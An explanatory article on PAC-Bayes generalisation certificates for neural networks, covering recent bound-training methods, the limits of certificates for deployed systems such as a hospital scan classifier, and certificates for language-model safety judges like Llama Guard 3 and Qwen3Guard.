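In 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues, including Shawe-Taylor, conceded the main objection. They write that learnt priors produce strong models and tight bounds, but that on tasks such as CIFAR-10 the approach "becomes equivalent to a train-test split pipeline", with PAC-Bayes as an added complication. As evidence they cite the 2021 results, in which the posteriors had negligible divergence from their priors and performed no better. The claim about performance is slightly too strong, given the results for the nine-layer networks. They therefore set learnt priors aside and try to improve certificates with data-free priors, which allow every example to be used for both training and certification.

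They first derive two new formulas for the bound. Multiplying out the quadratic bound from the previous section gives

L̂ + K + √(2L̂K + K²)

where L̂ is the empirical risk and K is the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. One new bound drops the K² under the root:

L̂ + K + √(2L̂K)

The other keeps the quadratic formula but replaces K with K(1 − L̂), which is always smaller. Both are tighter than the quadratic bound on any data.

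For a good classifier, the new bounds improve only slightly on the quadratic bound. With an empirical risk of 2% and a K of 0.0015, they are 2.92% and 2.93%, against 2.94%. For the data-free MNIST network in the worked example, they are 39.6% and 41.9%, better than the quadratic bound's 44.7% but worse than the classic bound's 35.8%. Since people use the exact calculation for the final certificate, the formulas matter mainly as training objectives.

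Training can also use the exact bound directly. The bound is the value q that solves kl(L̂‖q) = K. There is no formula for q, but differentiating both sides of the equation shows how q changes with L̂ and K, which gives the gradient needed for training. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* had already trained on an exact inversion of the kl.

The remaining contribution deals with the mismatch between cross-entropy and the error rate. García-Pérez and colleagues observed that the two rise and fall almost in proportion during training. In one of their MNIST networks, the rescaled cross-entropy was 0.058 and the error rate was 20.7%, a ratio of about 3.6. Their method estimates this ratio from running averages and multiplies the gradient of the cross-entropy by it. Training uses the result in place of the gradient of the error rate, so it can balance errors against the KL term.

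They tested the methods on MNIST with the same fully connected architecture as in 2021 and a data-free prior. The table shows the error-rate certificates. In the last column, they trained on cross-entropy but also tuned the weight of the KL term.

| Bound used in training | Cross-entropy | Estimated error rate | Cross-entropy, tuned KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 42.5% | 34.5% | 31.5% |
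| New bound without K² | 33.5% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Exact | 35.6% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

Training on the estimated error rate improved all three certificates. Tuning the KL weight improved them more and removed the differences between the bounds. García-Pérez and colleagues had predicted this because both changes alter the balance between the loss and the KL term, and the right weight can make up for a poor objective. The new methods therefore mostly remove the need to search for that weight.

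They did not improve on the earlier record. In 2021 the quadratic objective produced a certificate of 31.55% on this architecture, but the 2025 rerun gave 42.5%. The settings evidently matter a great deal, and comparing with the rerun alone would overstate the progress.

On CIFAR-10 the new methods made more difference. A four-layer network with 9,946 parameters got a certificate of 73.8% when García-Pérez and colleagues trained it on the exact bound and the estimated error rate, compared with 84.1% for the quadratic bound. With a five-layer network, only the exact bound produced a certificate (75.6%) below the 90% error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

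In the 2025 paper, García-Pérez and colleagues call these the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, overlooking the learnt-prior certificates of 2021. In the 2026 version, they narrow the claim to bounds whose priors do not depend on data. This restriction leads to weaker certificates. The 2021 certificates went as low as 16.67%, on far more accurate networks.

Larger networks did not improve the certificate. A four-layer network with 315,722 parameters had a certificate of 75.8%, two points worse than the network with 9,946 parameters. The bounds were vacuous for networks with nine or more layers. In the largest models, the KL divergence fell to zero, which means training left the posterior at its random starting point.

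García-Pérez and colleagues blame the KL term, which adds up movement over every weight. They argue that a trained network varies along far fewer dimensions than it has weights, and that the gap widens as networks get deeper. The steady certificates of the large Spambase networks are consistent with this, because a posterior that stays at a learnt prior has almost no movement to add up. García-Pérez and colleagues think it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes in its current form will explain why deep learning works so well, and suggest designing architectures and certification methods to suit each other.

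*Bound to Disagree* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and certifies a surrogate model instead. The network can be wrong on an example only if the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree. Limits on the surrogate's error and on the rate of disagreement therefore give a limit on the network's error. The surrogate's certificate can come from PAC-Bayes or compression-based bounds. The experiments include language models such as GPT-2, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative.

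## What a certificate can show about a deployed system

Papers Shawe-Taylor co-authored suggest uses for certificates beyond research. In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues wrote that certificates could help set "performance standards for algorithmic governance". They argue that a test error is only an average over one finite sample, whereas a certificate holds for the whole data source with stated confidence. A bound computed on held-out data does that too, and they don't describe what such a standard would require. In 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues called certification "vital in regulated domains" and gave diagnostic tools, credit risk models and self-driving vehicles as examples, but their experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

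Shawe-Taylor's public remarks are more cautious. In *An Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory and PAC-Bayesian Analysis* (2021), he says a sample of data should serve two goals, learning a predictor and certifying its performance, and he describes δ as the probability of "being misled by the training set". The abstract of a later talk, *Statistical Learning Theory for Modern Machine Learning* (2022), credits PAC-Bayes with value in assessing performance but also with exposing "mismatches between theory and practice".

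In an earlier interview, Synced's *Humans Don't Realize How Biased They Are* (2019), Shawe-Taylor said that theory had to catch up on when and why deep learning systems "work less well or are less robust". He also said that existing datasets reflect a Western way of seeing things, and that systems need data more relevant to their task. The interview doesn't mention certificates, but the point applies to them because a certificate computed on unrepresentative data is valid only for data from the same source. Morvant and Viallard, who gave a tutorial on PAC-Bayes in 2025, make the link to trustworthy AI more directly by presenting training on a bound as a way to build "certifiable" models.

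### Checking a certificate

Suppose a hospital receives a network that labels scans as healthy or diseased, with a certificate of 3%. The hospital first needs to know which loss the certificate bounds. If it is the rescaled cross-entropy that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use in training, the certificate guarantees only that the error rate is below about 50%.

Even a zero-one certificate can mislead, because it counts a missed case and a false alarm equally. If 2% of patients have the disease, a network that calls everyone healthy has a risk of 2% and could receive the 3% certificate. To bound the rate of missed cases, the hospital needs a separate certificate computed only on patients who have the disease.

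The certificate also applies to only one predictor, usually the randomised network, which redraws its weights for every scan. It may label the same scan differently on two occasions, so engineers may prefer to deploy the mean network or a majority vote among several draws. A majority vote errs only when at least half of its draws err, so its risk is at most twice that of the randomised network, or 6% here. No such rule covers the mean network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that its test error was close to the randomised network's on their datasets, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee the same for other networks. A hospital that wants to use the mean network should ask for a held-out bound on it.

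Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compute their certificates at 96.5% confidence. A regulator who received 1,000 independent certificates of this kind should be prepared for about 35 to be false, and in those cases the true risk could exceed the certified value by any amount. A false certificate is more likely if developers compute many and submit only the lowest. If they choose from 20 without correcting for the choice, the union bound guarantees only 30% confidence.

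Requiring more confidence raises the certificate only slightly. If the hospital's certificate comes from 30,000 scans, with an empirical risk of 2% and a KL divergence of 50, lowering δ from 0.025 to 0.001 would raise the certificate by about 0.03 percentage points.

Nobody can tell from the number whether the developers kept the prior separate from the certification set, so the hospital needs a record of which scans trained the prior, including any that trained a network the developers started from. The record should identify patients as well as scans, since two scans of one patient are not independent. If certification scans influenced the prior, the 3% figure is not guaranteed, and the developers would have to compute a new certificate on scans that did not influence the prior.

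### Moving the classifier to another hospital

Even if the certificate passes all these checks, it applies only to patients from the same source. Suppose the network gets 2% of easy cases and 12% of hard ones wrong. At the first hospital, where a tenth of the cases are hard, its risk is 3%. At a second hospital, where half are hard, the same network's risk is 7%. The original certificate is still valid for the first hospital, but it does not bound the risk at the second.

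The second hospital can protect itself by labelling some of its own scans. If the network misclassified 70 of 1,000, the exact held-out bound on its error rate at 95% confidence would be about 8.5%. The bound also holds for the randomised network if its weights are drawn afresh for each scan.

An average can also hide a higher risk for one group of patients within the first hospital. If a group makes up 5% of patients and has all the errors, a 3% risk overall means a 60% risk for that group. The developers could certify the group separately, but the certificate would be much weaker. With the same empirical risk and KL divergence as before, the certificate is 3.0% on all 30,000 scans and 8.5% on the group's 1,500, because the divergence is divided by a twentieth as many examples. Certifying several groups at once also requires a union bound.

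The certificate gives no guarantee for any individual patient. It can hold even if the network is wrong about every patient with an unusual anatomy, as long as such patients are rare.

Robustness to deliberate changes in the input needs its own certificate. A network can classify almost every ordinary scan correctly and still fail on scans that someone has altered slightly to mislead it. AIhub's *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025) is an interview with Chen Feng about PROSAC, a separate method for certifying performance under such attacks. Its guarantees also cover risk over a whole population.

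Wrong labels weaken the guarantee in a different way, because the certificate only limits how often the network disagrees with the labels. If radiologists mislabelled 5% of the scans, a network certified to have at most 3% error could be wrong about as many as 8% of patients.

The same-source assumption is even harder to meet in the other two uses that García-Pérez and colleagues name. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its labelled examples leave out the applicants it rejected. A self-driving car's successive camera frames are nearly identical, so 30,000 of them carry far less information than 30,000 independent images. The car's own decisions also affect what its cameras record next.

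### Certifying a judge of other models' outputs

The nearest current use of certificates in AI safety comes from another group. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify language models that judge whether a prompt or another model's response is safe. Developers use such judges to block or escalate outputs because people cannot review them all. The experiments cover five existing judges of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from Qwen3Guard.

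Lamb and colleagues freeze each judge's original weights and train a small update that adapts the judge to a new set of safety labels. They then certify the single resulting judge, without drawing weights at random. A Gaussian prior doesn't work here because it gives any single setting of the weights zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. So they round the update to a few bits per number and compress it into a short string of bits. Their prior assigns every possible string a probability fixed in advance, which roughly halves with each extra bit. When the posterior puts all its probability on one judge, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that judge's prior probability, or about 0.69 per bit.

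A low certificate therefore requires a very short update. LoRA, a standard method for fine-tuning language models, produced updates of 0.8 million to 28 million bits on the largest benchmark, and its certificates were vacuous for every judge and benchmark. Lamb and colleagues' variant, LoRA-GT, learns as few as one number per layer and uses fixed matrices to turn that number into changes to all the adapted weights in the layer. The largest Llama Guard model has 32 layers, so at two bits per number, the learned numbers take 64 bits. A scale shared by all the layers adds 16 bits, whereas separate scales would add 512. The full description also includes the random seed and a record of the settings chosen.

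These 80 bits, plus 11 to encode the length of the string, contribute about 63 to the KL divergence. Dividing this by the number of examples gives 0.08 for Egida, the smallest benchmark (792 examples), and 0.0002 for BeaverTails, the largest (300,567 examples).

The table gives the error-rate certificates for LoRA-GT at 95% confidence, with the test error in brackets. Lamb and colleagues use the same examples to train the update and compute the certificate. The number of examples is below each benchmark's name.

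| Judge | Egida (792) | OpenAI Moderation (1,344) | Aegis (28,984) | BeaverTails (300,567) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 36.7% (16.8%) | 25.8% (15.8%) | 18.6% (17.7%) | 17.4% (16.8%) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.5% (20.4%) | 30.5% (20.2%) | 32.2% (28.2%) | 22.6% (21.3%) |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 36.1% (17.3%) | 29.8% (14.9%) | 22.7% (13.9%) | 17.4% (16.5%) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 38.2% (14.3%) | 25.9% (13.4%) | 23.5% (17.6%) | 20.0% (18.2%) |
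| Qwen3Guard 8B | 36.0% (15.8%) | 26.5% (14.3%) | 17.8% (15.1%) | 16.9% (16.2%) |

The certificates are within two percentage points of the test error on BeaverTails, but about 19 to 24 points above it on Egida. Even a tight certificate here is a weak assurance of safety, because an error rate of 17% combines unsafe responses that the judge lets through with safe ones that it blocks.

Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the true label, coded as 0 or 1. The accuracy of that probability matters when developers block a response only above some threshold. A judge that always answered 50% would score 0.25. The Egida certificates are 0.31 to 0.34, so they don't rule out a judge that does no better than this.

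The short updates also make the judges less accurate. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally slight, and on BeaverTails LoRA-GT's test error is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. But for the smaller Llama Guard model on Aegis, LoRA-GT's test error is 28.2%, compared with 11.8% for LoRA.

They compared their certificates with held-out bounds, reserving between 0.1% and 50% of the training data for the held-out bounds. The certificates were tighter when the reserved share was small, by up to 27 points on Egida. The held-out bounds were tighter once the share reached about 10% on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two stayed within three points of each other. Lamb and colleagues object that a held-out bound uses up scarce labelled data, but a tenth of the data is a small share to set aside when deciding whether to rely on a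 judge.

A held-out bound can also certify the more accurate judges that LoRA produces. On Egida, the smallest Qwen3Guard model with a LoRA update misclassified 8.7% of 196 separate test examples, which gives an exact held-out bound of about 15% after correcting for the choice of the best of six settings. The LoRA-GT version of the same judge has a certificate of 36.7% and makes nearly twice as many errors. A performance standard based only on PAC-Bayes certificates would favour the worse judge.

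The choice of PAC-Bayes bound matters less than the length of the update. Lamb and colleagues use a bound that gives the same value as the exact inversion of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. The quadratic bound, which they call the Rivasplata certificate, was looser by about 6.9 percentage points on average, and the classic bound by about 1.5. This looseness doesn't affect the certificates of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, which come from the exact inversion.

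All of these guarantees hold only while the prompts keep coming from the same source and the judged model, its system prompt and its method of choosing words stay the same. Developers of language models often change these conditions. The BeaverTails certificates, for example, are for responses from a single model, Alpaca-7B. Egida's responses come from a mixture of ten models, and its certificates don't carry over to any one of them. Egida consists of attempts to trick models into unsafe answers, so its certificates cover attacks of that kind, but not ones that people devise later.

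The original judge must also not have learnt from the certification examples. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of any such overlap, but a user would need the judge's training records to confirm that there was none.

When a developer replaces the judged model, Lamb and colleagues recommend computing a new certificate, which takes one pass over a labelled sample of the new model's responses. This takes little compute, but someone has to label the responses. If those responses were not used to train the judge, they can also serve as a held-out test set, which gives a tighter bound without more labelling.
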